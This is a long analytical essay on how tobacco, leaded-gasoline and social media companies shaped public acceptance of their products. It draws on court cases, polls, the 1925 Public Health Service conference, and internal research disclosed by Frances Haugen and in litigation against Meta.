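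The companies hired historians to show what people knew decades ago. In History News Network's *Should Historians Be Working for the Tobacco Industry?*, Robert Proctor counted about 30 who had testified for the industry by February 2004, and two who had testified for smokers. Callard cites a later count of 50 historians in more than 314 American trials. Few specialized in tobacco. Some earned large sums, including David Sansing of the University of Mississippi, who received more than $500,000 for work on eight trials. Kenneth Ludmerer, a historian of medicine, admitted under oath that the industry's lawyers had drafted one of his expert reports to save him time, though he said it reflected his views.

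According to Cancer Health, John Geer, a political scientist who directs the Vanderbilt Poll, said in a 2014 deposition that the public was "broadly aware of the dangers of smoking by the mid-1950s". He called the data "rock-solid clear".

Geer's statement is defensible if "aware" means having heard of the danger or thinking that cigarettes do some kind of harm, but it is wrong if the word means that most people believed smoking caused lung cancer. Proctor and another historian, Louis Kyriakoudes, who have both testified for smokers, object that defence witnesses treat evidence that people had heard a claim as evidence that they believed it. Gallup has also called one defence historian's use of its 1954 polls misleading, because the same polls found widespread doubt.

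Proctor mainly criticizes the historians for what they leave out. He accepts that many people knew cigarettes were dangerous, and he does not accuse the witnesses of inventing evidence. But he asks whether the 12- and 13-year-olds who were just starting to smoke knew it, and whether they knew that cigarettes could cause emphysema, which a list of newspaper warnings cannot show. In *Everyone knew but no one had proof* (2006), Proctor adds that the industry's experts leave out the industry's part in spreading doubt. Historians who study what the public knew without looking at the companies' files will not find out why some people remained unsure.

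### What a Quebec court made of it

Judges have disagreed about the defence. According to *Epidemiological evidence in law*, South Korea's Supreme Court accepted a version of it, holding that cigarette makers had not failed to warn smokers because the dangers were already well known. A Quebec judge rejected the defence in 2015, after one of the most detailed examinations it has received.

In the Quebec case, lawyers for about a million addicted smokers and 100,000 people with lung cancer, throat cancer or emphysema sued the Canadian affiliates of three multinational tobacco companies. Duch testified for the companies about polls, and the historians David Flaherty and Jacques Lacoursière testified about newspapers. Justice Brian Riordan dismissed the historians' evidence about what people knew. He wrote that they had measured only how much attention the media had paid to the subject: "That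 is not knowledge. That is exposure." He also found it odd that the historians had firm views on the effect of articles and cartoons but none on the effect of cigarette advertisements in the same newspapers.

Court rules required the historians to hand over the clippings behind their testimony. Students had gathered these from four French-language dailies, copying advertisements and business news along with the health stories. Callard, of Physicians for a Smoke-Free Canada, sorted 9,765 items dating from 1950 to 1989. She found 3,521 advertisements for cigarette brands and 2,830 items that mentioned health. Health stories averaged no more than two per paper each month until after 1980.

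Callard's count weakens the claim that warnings had drowned out everything else. But it also gives some support to those who made that claim, because only 144 of the health items, about 5 per cent, denied or cast doubt on the harm. If doubt reached French-speaking Quebecers mainly through their newspapers, they did not get much of it. The count cannot show what readers believed, and it is only a rough guide to what they saw, because one person did all the sorting and Callard gave a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph on page 30.

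Riordan decided that the public should have known the risk of disease by January 1980, a date he took from Proctor's testimony for the smokers. The Canadian polls make that date look reasonable, since belief that smoking causes lung cancer rose from 58 per cent in 1971 to 81 per cent in early 1978. With that cutoff, the common-knowledge defence is much stronger against someone who took up smoking as an adult in 1985 than against someone who started in 1955.

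### Did smokers know how large the risk was?

People can believe that smoking causes cancer without knowing how often it does. The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued that smokers overestimated the risk. He used a 1985 survey in which about 3,000 Americans estimated how many of every 100 smokers would get lung cancer because they smoked. The average answer was about 43 overall and about 37 among smokers. Viscusi estimated the true figure at between 5 and 10. He also found that people who gave higher estimates were less likely to smoke, as one would expect if they were weighing the danger against the pleasure.

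The psychologist Paul Slovic replied that the question measured the wrong thing. It was about 100 strangers, and a smoker can think that many of them will get cancer while expecting to escape it himself. The question also ignored how the risk builds up over time. Young smokers tend to think that the next cigarette won't harm them and that they will stop before the damage builds up. They are often wrong about stopping, because they underestimate how addictive nicotine is. Slovic also noted that many smokers regret having started, and argued that regret should be less common if they had understood the risk properly at the outset.

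Viscusi answered that people also overestimated other effects, such as how many years smoking takes off a life. Both men have taken part in tobacco litigation, Viscusi as a witness for the companies and Slovic for their opponents.

They were largely measuring different things. Someone can overestimate the risk to smokers in general and still underestimate the chance of becoming unable to quit. The second mistake matters a great deal in judging whether a smoker chose the risk, since a 16-year-old who expects to smoke for two years has not agreed to smoke for forty. Gallup's 1999 poll suggests that adults can make the same mistake. In it, 77 per cent of smokers said they could quit if they decided to, although 65 per cent had already made a serious effort to stop.

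Viscusi's result also doesn't help the companies against many of the smokers who sued them, because it describes beliefs long after those smokers started. By 1985, more than 90 per cent of Americans accepted that cigarettes cause lung cancer. Even if smokers exaggerated the risk by then, people who started smoking in 1954 may not have, since most people at that time had not yet accepted that the risk existed.

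### From doubt to consent

The companies have used both defences. According to History News Network, their witnesses have argued that everyone knew cigarettes were dangerous, but also that scientists could still honestly disagree after 1964. The supposed disagreement would excuse the companies for having denied the harm. *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (Medical Xpress, 2007) quotes Proctor's summary of the position: "everyone knew but no one had proof".

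The two claims fit badly together in an argument about consent, although they do not strictly contradict each other, because people can believe something before scientists have proved it. If the evidence was uncertain enough for a company with its own chemists to honestly reject it, a smoker who had doubts was being reasonable and did not knowingly accept a deadly risk. The company should have believed the evidence too if it was so plain that any smoker should have. Riordan used this reasoning to treat the defence as an admission that the companies had also known of the danger while they sold cigarettes without warnings.

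Many Americans nevertheless agreed with the companies that smokers were responsible for their own health problems. In 1994, 64 per cent told Gallup that smokers were mostly or completely to blame, and 25 per cent blamed the companies. By 1999, after many of the industry's internal papers had become public, 55 per cent blamed smokers and 30 per cent blamed the companies.

A smoker who never believed the companies' denials was not deceived by them, and his choice may have been informed even though they were trying to mislead him. Since 2006 Florida's courts have had to try smokers' claims one at a time, which at least lets a jury consider what a particular person believed and when.

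A company that claims authority from a whole population's acceptance cannot separate the people it misled from the rest. For cigarettes, nobody knows how large either group was, and the companies are partly to blame. For decades they told people that the danger was unproven, then offered those people's continued smoking as evidence that they had accepted the danger.

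## How did leaded gasoline come to seem harmless?

Americans became afraid of leaded gasoline less than two years after it went on sale. In October 1924, men who made the lead additive began to hallucinate and die. Newspapers reported the story on their front pages, and several cities and states banned the fuel. Yet within a few years nearly all American gasoline contained lead, and the government did not begin to phase it out until the 1970s. The makers of leaded gasoline had to reassure people who had already read that the additive killed workers, whereas cigarette companies tried to keep worried smokers from becoming convinced of a danger.

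Leaded gasoline contained tetraethyl lead, an additive that prevents engine knock, the metallic rattle a car makes when its fuel burns too early. Thomas Midgley's group at General Motors discovered this effect in December 1921, and treated gasoline went on sale in February 1923. In 1924, General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to market the additive. The chemical company DuPont, which owned a large share of General Motors, also manufactured it.

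Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust from exhausts would probably hang over busy streets, as Rosner and Markowitz recount in *A 'Gift of God'?*. The Surgeon General asked DuPont's chairman whether anyone had considered the danger. Midgley replied that the question had received "very serious consideration". He acknowledged that there were no experimental data, but predicted that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

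### The deaths of 1924

The deaths that alarmed the public happened at a Standard Oil refinery at Bayway, New Jersey, across the harbour from New York's newspapers. Men snatched at imaginary insects, and some became so violent that they were put in straitjackets. One worker, Joseph Leslie, survived but spent the next 40 years in a psychiatric hospital, while most of his family thought he was dead (Kovarik, 2005, *ETHYL*).

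Accounts of the death toll differ, partly because they cover different plants and periods. Five men at Bayway died within about a week, and Rosner and Markowitz count another 35 with severe symptoms in a workforce of 49. Kovarik agrees on the five but counts seven deaths at Bayway overall, so two more men probably died later. He also reports ten deaths at a DuPont plant and at least two at a General Motors site in Dayton, Ohio, for a total of at least 19. Several of these men died before the Bayway disaster, but few people outside the companies knew then what had killed them.

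Standard Oil would not at first tell reporters what the Bayway men had inhaled. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, identified it for them and warned that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could drive passers-by mad. He was wrong about the car because General Motors had told him in 1922 that cars would carry the pure compound in a second tank, and he did not yet know that the gasoline on sale contained only about one part in a thousand. Within days he corrected himself and warned instead that dust from exhausts would poison people slowly. The companies could fairly object to his first warning, but diluting the additive did not rule out slow poisoning, because lead builds up in the body.

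On 30 October Midgley poured a liquid over his hands in front of reporters, held the bottle under his nose for a minute, and blamed the deaths on workers who had ignored instructions. Kovarik (1994), in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, suspects the liquid was harmless glycerine. Midgley had told fellow chemists months earlier that dipping a finger in the real compound caused insomnia and loss of appetite. About a year before, he had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from his own lead poisoning.

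New York City, New York State, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded gasoline, and New York City kept its ban for more than three years. Company histories later blamed newspapers for creating hysteria. Kovarik tested this by collecting 124 articles published in seven New York papers between October 1924 and January 1926. He found little sensationalism and no evidence of panic. The New York Times gave 36 per cent of its coverage to industry sources and 17 per cent to university scientists, while the more liberal World gave industry 26 per cent and scientists 42 per cent. Newspaper articles are only indirect evidence of what readers thought, but the industry's own medical adviser, Robert Kehoe, also recalled widespread public apprehension, which he considered unjustified.

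### The name and the Bureau of Mines study

Before the deaths became public, Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors, had given the product a reassuring name, "Ethyl", which left out lead and could be confused with ethyl alcohol, a fuel additive drivers already knew. According to Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, the companies kept the word "lead" out of the firm's name and sales literature to avoid alarming people. A 1927 advertisement in Life magazine promised more power on hills and less gear-shifting without mentioning lead. The name could not hide much in 1924, when the newspapers were full of lead poisoning, but it probably mattered more for people who learned to drive ten years later and knew the product only from the pump.

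General Motors also wanted evidence that the fuel was safe, but expected people to distrust its own studies. In 1923 it agreed to pay the US Bureau of Mines, a federal research agency, to expose animals to exhaust from engines burning the fuel. Rosner and Markowitz trace how the company's control grew. The first agreement kept progress reports from the press but left the Bureau fairly free to publish its conclusions. In June 1924 General Motors gained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the new Ethyl company asked that manuscripts be subject to its "comment, criticism, and approval", and the Bureau agreed.

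Bureau staff even wrote "ethyl" instead of "lead" in letters to one another. When the chief chemist questioned this, a superintendent explained that a leak to the newspapers would do less harm if the word "lead" did not appear. Yet in July 1924, a company research director told the American Medical Association that the study, which was still under way, would show no danger of lead poisoning from exhaust.

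The Bureau released its preliminary findings the day after the fifth Bayway death. It judged the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote", and the Times ran the headline "No Peril to Public Seen in Ethyl Gas". Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading US expert on lead, objected that the researchers had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust collect, so the animals escaped the kind of exposure that worried her. Hubert Work, the cabinet secretary responsible for the Bureau, later admitted that people had taken the findings as final when they were "really a progress report". His remark appears in the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925), the transcript of a meeting where the two sides confronted each other.

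The study meets the test for manufactured acceptance because Ethyl could have blocked an unfavourable result. The work of Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official with a reputation for independence, also meets it. While consulting for Ethyl, he advised the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group that opposed the fuel, and secretly passed the group's criticisms to the government. He also wrote an editorial for the American Journal of Public Health that endorsed the fuel's "complete safety". The editorial was unsigned, so readers would have taken it for the profession's judgement.

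### The claim that nothing else would work

In April 1925 Midgley told the American Chemical Society that, as far as science knew, tetraethyl lead was the only available material that could prevent engine knock. If that was true, a ban would have meant giving up better engines and wasting oil when many people expected it to run out, so the public would have had a reason to accept some risk.

Midgley knew that other materials could reduce knock. The Nation reports that in October 1921 he drove a car to a meeting of engineers in Indianapolis using gasoline containing 30 per cent alcohol, and praised its "tremendous advantages". The following year he wrote that engineers had known for some time that alcohol and benzene reduced knock. Standard Oil itself sold gasoline blended with benzol, a form of benzene. In September 1925 one of its executives, Frank Howard, wrote to Kettering that such blends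 equalled or surpassed Ethyl at preventing knock. He added that the company's blend was too well established around Baltimore and Washington to replace.

Lead's main attraction was its low cost. A few grams, costing about a penny, would treat a gallon of gasoline, whereas alcohol had to make up 10 to 20 per cent of the mixture. In 1923 Midgley calculated that the company could take a fifth of the gasoline market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. The executives told the public that no substitute existed, which their own papers contradict. They might have defended the narrower claim that nothing else was as cheap. Not every substitute was safe either, and Kovarik rates alcohol as safer than benzene. Newspapers printed Midgley's assertion that there was no substitute alongside Hamilton's insistence that chemists could find something better, and readers never learned who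 was right.

### The conference of May 1925

The Surgeon General invited industry, labour and public health experts to a meeting in Washington on 20 May 1925. Rosner and Markowitz write that Ethyl announced a halt in sales at the end of the meeting, but in the transcript, delegates discuss a halt that had already begun. In *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, Nriagu (1998) dates the halt to 5 May and calls it a masterful piece of public relations.

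Howard, speaking for the companies, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would make each gallon of gasoline go much further. He said they could not justify abandoning it out of fear and would do so only on the basis of facts. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau replied that it had been no gift of God to the men it had killed, who numbered 11 as she understood it.

The main disagreement was over the burden of proof. Kehoe promised that the company would withdraw the fuel at once if anyone showed "an actual hazard" to the public. Henderson thought that nobody should sell such a substance until someone had proved it harmless. His standard is hard to meet, as defenders of lead still pointed out in the 1970s, because no one can be certain that any substance is completely safe. But Kehoe's standard put all the risk of delay on the public, because if the fuel was harmful, people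 would breathe the lead for the many years it took to prove it. Nriagu draws on Alan Loeb's point that Ethyl could keep selling the fuel whether or not it was safe.

Two health officials proposed a resolution calling for an expert committee and for sales to stop until it reported. Howard said the companies were inclined to agree about stopping, but that they "object most strenuously to this conference taking such action". The delegates instead endorsed the company's own decision to suspend sales temporarily, calling it wise. They also asked for an investigation paid for only with public money, and for a second public conference to hear the results. The Surgeon General had no legal power to stop sales, but the new wording presented the suspension as the company's choice, which the company could reverse.

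### What the 1926 committee found

The committee had about seven months and examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati. Of these, 77 were drivers who had used leaded gasoline for about two years, and 57 were garage or filling station workers who handled it. The committee compared them with 57 similar men who used ordinary gasoline and 61 industrial workers known to be heavily exposed to lead dust. Some of the men had damaged red blood cells, but none of the drivers or garage workers showed the obvious signs of lead poisoning.

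To estimate how much lead everyone else would breathe, the committee relied on a test from Ethyl's own laboratory. The chemists found only a small part of the lead in the exhaust, so they concluded that about 70 per cent of it "must have remained in the engine". An engine could not retain lead at that rate for long, because a car that burned 500 gallons a year, with 2 grams of lead in each, would accumulate another 700 grams every year. Kovarik argues that an engine stores lead only when it is new to the fuel and that Ethyl's chemist must have known this. The resulting estimate of lead in street air was far below what independent researchers measured in the 1960s, although some of the difference came from the growth in traffic.

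In January 1926 the committee reported that there were at present "no good grounds" for banning leaded gasoline, provided proper regulations governed its sale and use. It added that longer and wider use might cause chronic disease of a less obvious kind, and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". It urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue the work.

The government did not continue the research. Kehoe argued that since nobody had found an immediate danger, the industry rather than the public should pay for further studies, and the Public Health Service accepted this. Newspapers mentioned the committee's call for more research, but according to Nriagu, most coverage gave the impression that leaded gasoline had been found safe. Press interest had already fallen sharply after the conference, and sales resumed in June 1926.

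This reassurance came partly from people outside the companies. The committee included respected university scientists, and many public health officials sincerely thought it unfair to ban a useful product without proof of harm. People who trusted the committee's conclusion in 1926 were relying on an independent review, though it was hurried and relied on company figures. The case that industry manufactured public acceptance is stronger for the following decades, when no independent researchers carried out the further study the committee had asked for.

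### How one laboratory defined the science

Kehoe, a young physiologist at the University of Cincinnati, began working for General Motors in 1924. He became medical director of the Ethyl company and head of the Kettering Laboratory, which the industry built and equipped for him. The industry also paid his salary, except for one dollar a year from the university.

Kehoe argued that people absorb lead naturally, that the body has ways of coping with it, that it does no harm below a certain threshold, and that the public's exposure was far below that threshold. He had reasons for each claim. He found lead in everyone he tested and concluded that people had always carried it. He also gave volunteers measured doses of lead to eat or breathe, sometimes for years, and found that they came to excrete about as much as they took in.

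Kehoe put the threshold for poisoning at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. Kovarik gives a figure of 60 for children, although Nriagu quotes Kehoe in 1966 applying what amounts to the adult limit even to infants. At these levels, a doctor could notice symptoms such as convulsions or colic. If lead only made a child slightly slower at reading, the child would not count as poisoned under Kehoe's method.

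Kehoe's theory was also flawed because he looked for the natural level of lead in people already contaminated by gasoline, paint and food cans. Measuring more of them could not have exposed the flaw, because the results would again have made lead look normal.

Few other scientists could check Kehoe's work. The government had left the subject to industry, and laboratories without industry money did little research on it. Kehoe boasted that his laboratory was the only source of new information. He held senior posts in the main professional bodies for occupational medicine, so the people who wrote the standards often relied on him. In 1943 the physician Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children who had suffered lead poisoning. According to Kovarik, lead industry officials offered Byers research support and threatened to sue when he refused it, and his work did not continue.

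The lead industry paid for decades of research on lead itself, whereas the cigarette companies' Council for Tobacco Research paid for excellent science on almost everything except smoking. Kehoe may well have believed all his results, and neither Kovarik nor Nriagu offers evidence that he faked any. The public could still be badly misled, because the only well-funded laboratory in the field used a method that could not detect subtle harm, and its sponsor had no reason to want a better one.

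### Patterson, Needleman and the threshold

Clair Patterson, the California Institute of Technology geochemist who ended Kehoe's dominance of the subject, came to it by accident. He was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, but his samples kept picking up lead from the air, the water and even his own hair. He developed much stricter ways of keeping his laboratory clean, which let him see that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for a natural background.

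In 1965 Patterson published an article arguing that Kehoe had confused typical lead levels with natural ones. He estimated that pre-industrial air had contained about 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, while city air contained more than 1 microgram, about 2,000 times as much. He calculated that Americans had at least 100 times the natural amount of lead in their blood. Kehoe reviewed the article before publication and called Patterson "woefully ignorant", but recommended printing it so that others could demolish it.

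Both men testified in June 1966 before a Senate committee chaired by Edmund Muskie. Kehoe said he saw no reasonable basis for anxiety about lead in the air. Patterson accused public health agencies of violating their duties by letting the industry help decide whether its own product was dangerous. He lost research funding and nearly lost his job after university board members with ties to the oil industry pressured his dean. Later measurements of polar ice and ocean sediments supported him.

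Patterson had disproved the claim that modern lead levels were natural, but he had not shown directly that they harmed anyone. That evidence came largely from Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist who realised in the 1970s that children's teeth would record past exposure better than a blood test. He and his colleagues collected teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren. After allowing for differences such as family background, they found that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on every measure of school performance. Such a study cannot rule out every other cause, but researchers elsewhere repeated the result.

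In 1982 a scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data. Another complaint, which originated with a law firm representing Ethyl, led to a National Institutes of Health inquiry in 1991. Both investigations cleared him. Meanwhile, medical authorities lowered the lead level at which they considered a child poisoned from 40 micrograms in 1972 to 25 in 1985, 15 in 1990 and 10 soon afterwards. Needleman and David Gee later put the level associated with harm at 5 or less and reported no sign of a safe threshold.

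### The phase-out and the fall in blood lead

The United States began to phase out leaded gasoline partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, a reason unrelated to its toxicity. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required 90 per cent cuts in three other pollutants from car exhausts. General Motors favoured using catalytic converters to make these cuts, so new cars needed unleaded fuel. General Motors had introduced leaded gasoline, but it had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and now had a reason to want lead removed.

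In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline in stages from an average of 2.2 grams a gallon. Ethyl sued, and in 1974 a three-judge panel struck down the rules as arbitrary. The full appeals court restored them in 1976, holding that the Clean Air Act was precautionary and that the EPA did not have to prove actual harm before regulating. This reversed the burden of proof that Kehoe had won for the industry in 1925. The limit fell to 0.1 grams a gallon in January 1986, and Congress's ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect ten years later. Nearly every country had phased out leaded gasoline by 2012, according to Needleman and Gee.

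In the mid-1970s American children under six had an average of 16.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. This was safe by Kehoe's threshold, but by the standard of the early 1990s the average young child had lead poisoning. By 1996 the average blood lead level had fallen to 3.6. Lead paint and lead solder in food cans also exposed children to lead, so gasoline may not explain the whole fall. But blood lead dropped in many other countries as they phased out leaded gasoline, which is strong evidence that it was a major source.

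The number of people harmed is less certain. The EPA estimated in 1985 that lead-related heart disease had killed up to 5,000 Americans a year before the phase-out. Kovarik's 2013 introduction to *The Ethyl Controversy* (1993) cites a 2010 United Nations estimate of close to 1.1 million deaths a year worldwide. Both figures come from models, because a doctor can seldom tell whether lead caused a particular heart attack. The global figure is much more speculative.

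### How the controversy disappeared

By the time scientists questioned the safety of leaded gasoline again, almost everyone had forgotten the alarm of 1924. None of the lawyers in the 1974 case over the EPA's rules knew about it. When Chicago banned leaded gasoline in 1984, the New York Times called the ordinance the first of its kind, although the paper had reported on similar bans sixty years earlier. In 1985 Rosner and Markowitz wrote that most public health experts thought the controversy had begun in the 1970s.

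The companies helped people forget the early objections to leaded gasoline. Kovarik found that until the 1970s nearly every published history of the episode drew on accounts by General Motors and Ethyl employees, who described a brilliant discovery and a hysterical press. Independent writers repeated these stories, including details that Kovarik could not confirm from the newspapers. Many company papers stayed closed, and one large collection from Midgley's office became available only in 1992. But people also forget old news on their own. By 1950 a driver would have seen leaded gasoline at almost every filling station for most of his adult life, and would have had little reason to ask whether anyone had objected to it.

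Such a driver had probably never heard that leaded gasoline was dangerous, and he had not weighed the danger against the benefit of better engines. He accepted the fuel in the sense that he used it without worrying. That is much weaker than the informed approval a company would need to claim that the public had authorised its decision. The companies no longer had to persuade him, because their early reassurances had worked and the fuel had become ordinary.

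It is also unclear how far public opinion ever turned against leaded gasoline. The main histories rely on newspapers, government records and company papers, not opinion polls. Public pressure for cleaner air helped bring about the 1970 Act, but its exhaust limits covered other pollutants. Scientists then showed that lead was doing harm, and regulators forced refiners to remove it. In 1985 leaded fuel still made up 40 per cent of the gasoline Americans bought.

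## Did social media companies cultivate public goodwill, and how far has it reversed?

Pollsters have tracked Americans' views of technology companies since about 2010, whereas historians of leaded gasoline have no opinion polls to draw on. Public opinion of the technology companies was very favourable in the mid-2010s and much less so by the end of the decade. In 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lost two jury trials over harm to young people. Yet most people keep using the platforms, and scientists still disagree about how much harm they do to adolescents.

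### How opinion changed

In 2010, 68 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, that technology companies were having a positive effect on the country. That share was 71 per cent in 2015 but had fallen to 50 per cent by July 2019, while the share who saw a negative effect had risen from 17 to 33 per cent (Pew Research Center, *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies’ impact*). Positive views fell from 72 to 44 per cent among Republicans and from 74 to 54 per cent among Democrats (UPI, 2019).

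"Technology companies" is a broad category. Lifeway Research's *Americans say churches more helpful than Congress, less than Google* (2016) gives Google and Apple as examples, and someone who liked their phone could have answered favourably in 2015 without thinking of Facebook. Mercatus Center's *Amidst "Techlash," Many Americans Still View Technology Industry in a Positive Light* reports that opinions of churches, colleges and the news media also worsened, and that technology companies still came second among the institutions in the 2019 poll.

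*Republicans increasingly critical of several major U.S. institutions* (Van Green, 2021) reported that the share of Republicans with a positive view of technology companies fell further, from 58 per cent in 2019 to 38 per cent in 2021, while Democrats became more positive. The 2019 figure for Republicans is 14 points higher than the one in the July 2019 poll, probably because Pew had changed how it asked the question, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

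Pew has also asked about social media by name. In 2020, 64 per cent of Americans said it had a mostly negative effect on the way things were going in the country. The figure was the same in February 2024, when 10 per cent called the effect mostly positive (Pew Research Center, *Americans’ Views of Technology Companies*, 2024). Pew's main questions differ too much for their answers to be compared directly.

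| What Pew asked Americans | Who answered | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies have a positive effect on the country | Adults | 71% (2015) | 50% (2019) |
| Social media has a mostly negative effect on the country | Adults | 64% (2020) | 64% (2024) |
| Social media companies have too much power in politics | Adults | 72% (2020) | 78% (2024) |
| Social media has a mostly negative effect on people my age | Ages 13 to 17 | 32% (2022) | 48% (2024) |

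Many adults seem to object to the platforms for political reasons. In 2024, 93 per cent of Republicans and 74 per cent of Democrats thought it likely that the platforms deliberately censor political opinions they dislike. When Pew asked critics in 2020 to explain their view, they mentioned misinformation, hate and harassment in particular. Someone who dislikes Facebook because it seems to silence conservatives or let racists speak has not discovered a hidden danger the way smokers did.

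In Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and Mental Health* (2025), 48 per cent of teenagers thought social media was mostly bad for people their age, but only 14 per cent thought it was mostly bad for themselves. CSBA's *Mental Health Awareness Month* reports that 58 per cent of the 1,391 teenagers surveyed said it was neither good nor bad for them. Slovic thought that smokers made a similar exception for themselves. But the teenagers may be right about themselves and may have got their view of other teenagers from the news.

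### What the companies did to win goodwill

Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in 2012 that he had built the company "to accomplish a social mission" of making the world more open and connected. Andrew Bosworth, a senior executive, put the idea more bluntly in a 2016 internal memo, writing that connecting people justified all the company's work on growth, even if someone died in a terrorist attack planned with its tools. After BuzzFeed News published the memo in 2018, Zuckerberg said he strongly disagreed with it, and Bosworth said he had written it to provoke debate.

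Social media companies' talk of connecting people was closer to ordinary advertising than to concealment, and it was partly true. Most American teenagers still say that social media makes them feel more connected to their friends (Pew Research Center, 2025). People could also judge the product from their own experience. It is therefore hard to argue that Facebook manufactured most of the goodwill it had in 2015, when it offered a free service that people enjoyed and journalists often praised.

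Facebook's political spending grew as the company became larger and more controversial. It spent about $200,000 on lobbying the US federal government in 2009 and about $20 million in 2021, according to disclosure records compiled by the research group OpenSecrets. It also helped set up and fund American Edge, an advocacy group whose advertisements warned that new competition laws would hurt small businesses and American security. Shopkeepers made this case in the group's advertisements, and viewers would not necessarily have known that Facebook was helping to pay for them.

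Facebook paid for campaigns against its rivals too. In 2011 it hired the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller, which urged journalists to write about privacy problems at Google. Facebook admitted hiring the firm but denied wanting a smear campaign. In 2022 the Washington Post reported that Meta was paying a consulting firm, Targeted Victory, to turn the public against TikTok. The firm placed opinion articles and letters in local newspapers and promoted stories about dangerous crazes attributed to TikTok, some of which had started on Facebook. Meta confirmed the arrangement and said TikTok, like any platform, should face scrutiny in line with its success.

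The cigarette companies, by contrast, had agreed not to criticise one another's products on health grounds. Rivals' attacks can inform the public, and some of the criticism of TikTok and Google was fair. But newspaper readers could not judge a letter properly without knowing that a competitor's consultants were behind it.

Technology companies also give grants to academics, employ them and run studies with them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, found that about half of the social media research in leading journals had disclosable ties to industry, most of which were not disclosed. Research with such ties tended to focus less on the effects of platform-wide features. This is a milder version of the bias in what the tobacco companies' research council funded. The pattern does not prove that technology companies steered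 researchers, since those who already preferred other questions may have found it easier to work with the companies.

Outside researchers also depend on the platforms for data. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with information that volunteers had agreed to share. Facebook said its privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required it to act, but an agency official publicly contradicted this. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics had used to see which posts were spreading. Meta offered approved researchers a replacement that most news organisations could not use.

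In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained information on as many as 87 million Facebook users, which an academic had collected through a quiz app. Facebook had good reason to tighten its data rules after this scandal, but the tighter rules also made it harder to check the company's claims about its effects on users.

Most of these efforts came after 2015, and several came after the fall in public opinion that Pew recorded in 2019, so they cannot explain why people liked technology companies in the first place. If Meta hoped these efforts would restore its reputation, the polls show little sign that they did.

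### What Frances Haugen disclosed

Frances Haugen, a product manager, left Facebook in 2021 with copies of thousands of pages of internal documents. She gave them to Congress, the federal securities regulator and the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing articles about them that September. The most damaging documents concerned research on how Instagram affects teenagers.

For one project in 2019, Instagram's researchers interviewed about 40 teenagers at length in the United States and Britain and surveyed about 2,500 online. For another, they surveyed about 22,000 users in six countries about problems such as loneliness, anxiety and unhappiness with their bodies. People who reported a problem then said whether Instagram made it better, made it worse or had no effect.

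On one slide the researchers wrote, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The figure applied only to girls who had said they had body image problems, and NPR reported that it came from about 150 answers. If half of all girls had such problems, one third of them would be about one in six of all girls.

Facebook replied that the Journal had picked the worst results. It said that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, all except body image, teenage girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. But people are poor judges of what causes their moods, which weakens the favourable answers as much as the unfavourable ones. Someone who scrolls through Instagram when lonely may feel that it helps, even if an evening with friends would have helped more.

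The studies are stronger evidence of what Facebook knew and kept to itself. In March 2021 Zuckerberg told Congress that research had found that using social apps to connect with other people can benefit mental health. In August two senators asked him for the company's internal research on young people. Facebook sent a six-page reply without the research and said it knew of no expert consensus on how much screen time was too much.

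That last statement was true, as was the cigarette companies' claim in January 1954 that experts still disagreed. But Facebook had unfavourable findings about its own product that parents and senators did not have. Withholding them meets the test for manufactured acceptance, because it would have reassured parents equally well if Instagram had been very harmful. It is unclear how much it did reassure them, since a year earlier 64 per cent of American adults already thought social media had a bad effect on the country.

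### The study Meta stopped

In November 2025 a court unsealed filings in a lawsuit by American school districts against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. The districts' lawyers described a 2020 study called Project Mercury, in which Meta and the survey company Nielsen asked people to stop using Facebook or Instagram and measured how they felt. According to the lawyers' filing, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less.

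The lawyers allege that Meta then ended the project without publishing the result. They say staff blamed the negative finding on existing media coverage of the company, while a researcher privately wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee reportedly worried that keeping quiet would look like what the tobacco companies did when they learned cigarettes were harmful.

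Meta said it stopped the study because its method was flawed. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, argued that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they gave it up, which could have been an effect of their expectations. This objection is serious, because participants necessarily know they have left Facebook, but it does not explain why Meta could not have published the result with that caveat. The account of the study comes from lawyers suing Meta, who chose which messages to quote.

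Meta did cooperate with a larger experiment on the same question. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025) compared adults paid to leave one of the platforms for the six weeks before the 2020 US election with people who left for only the first week. Leaving Facebook for the full period improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. The Facebook effect would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. If Project Mercury found effects of about that size, Meta was hiding a small average harm to adults, much less serious than what the cigarette companies' chemists had found. Neither experiment provides much evidence about 13-year-olds.

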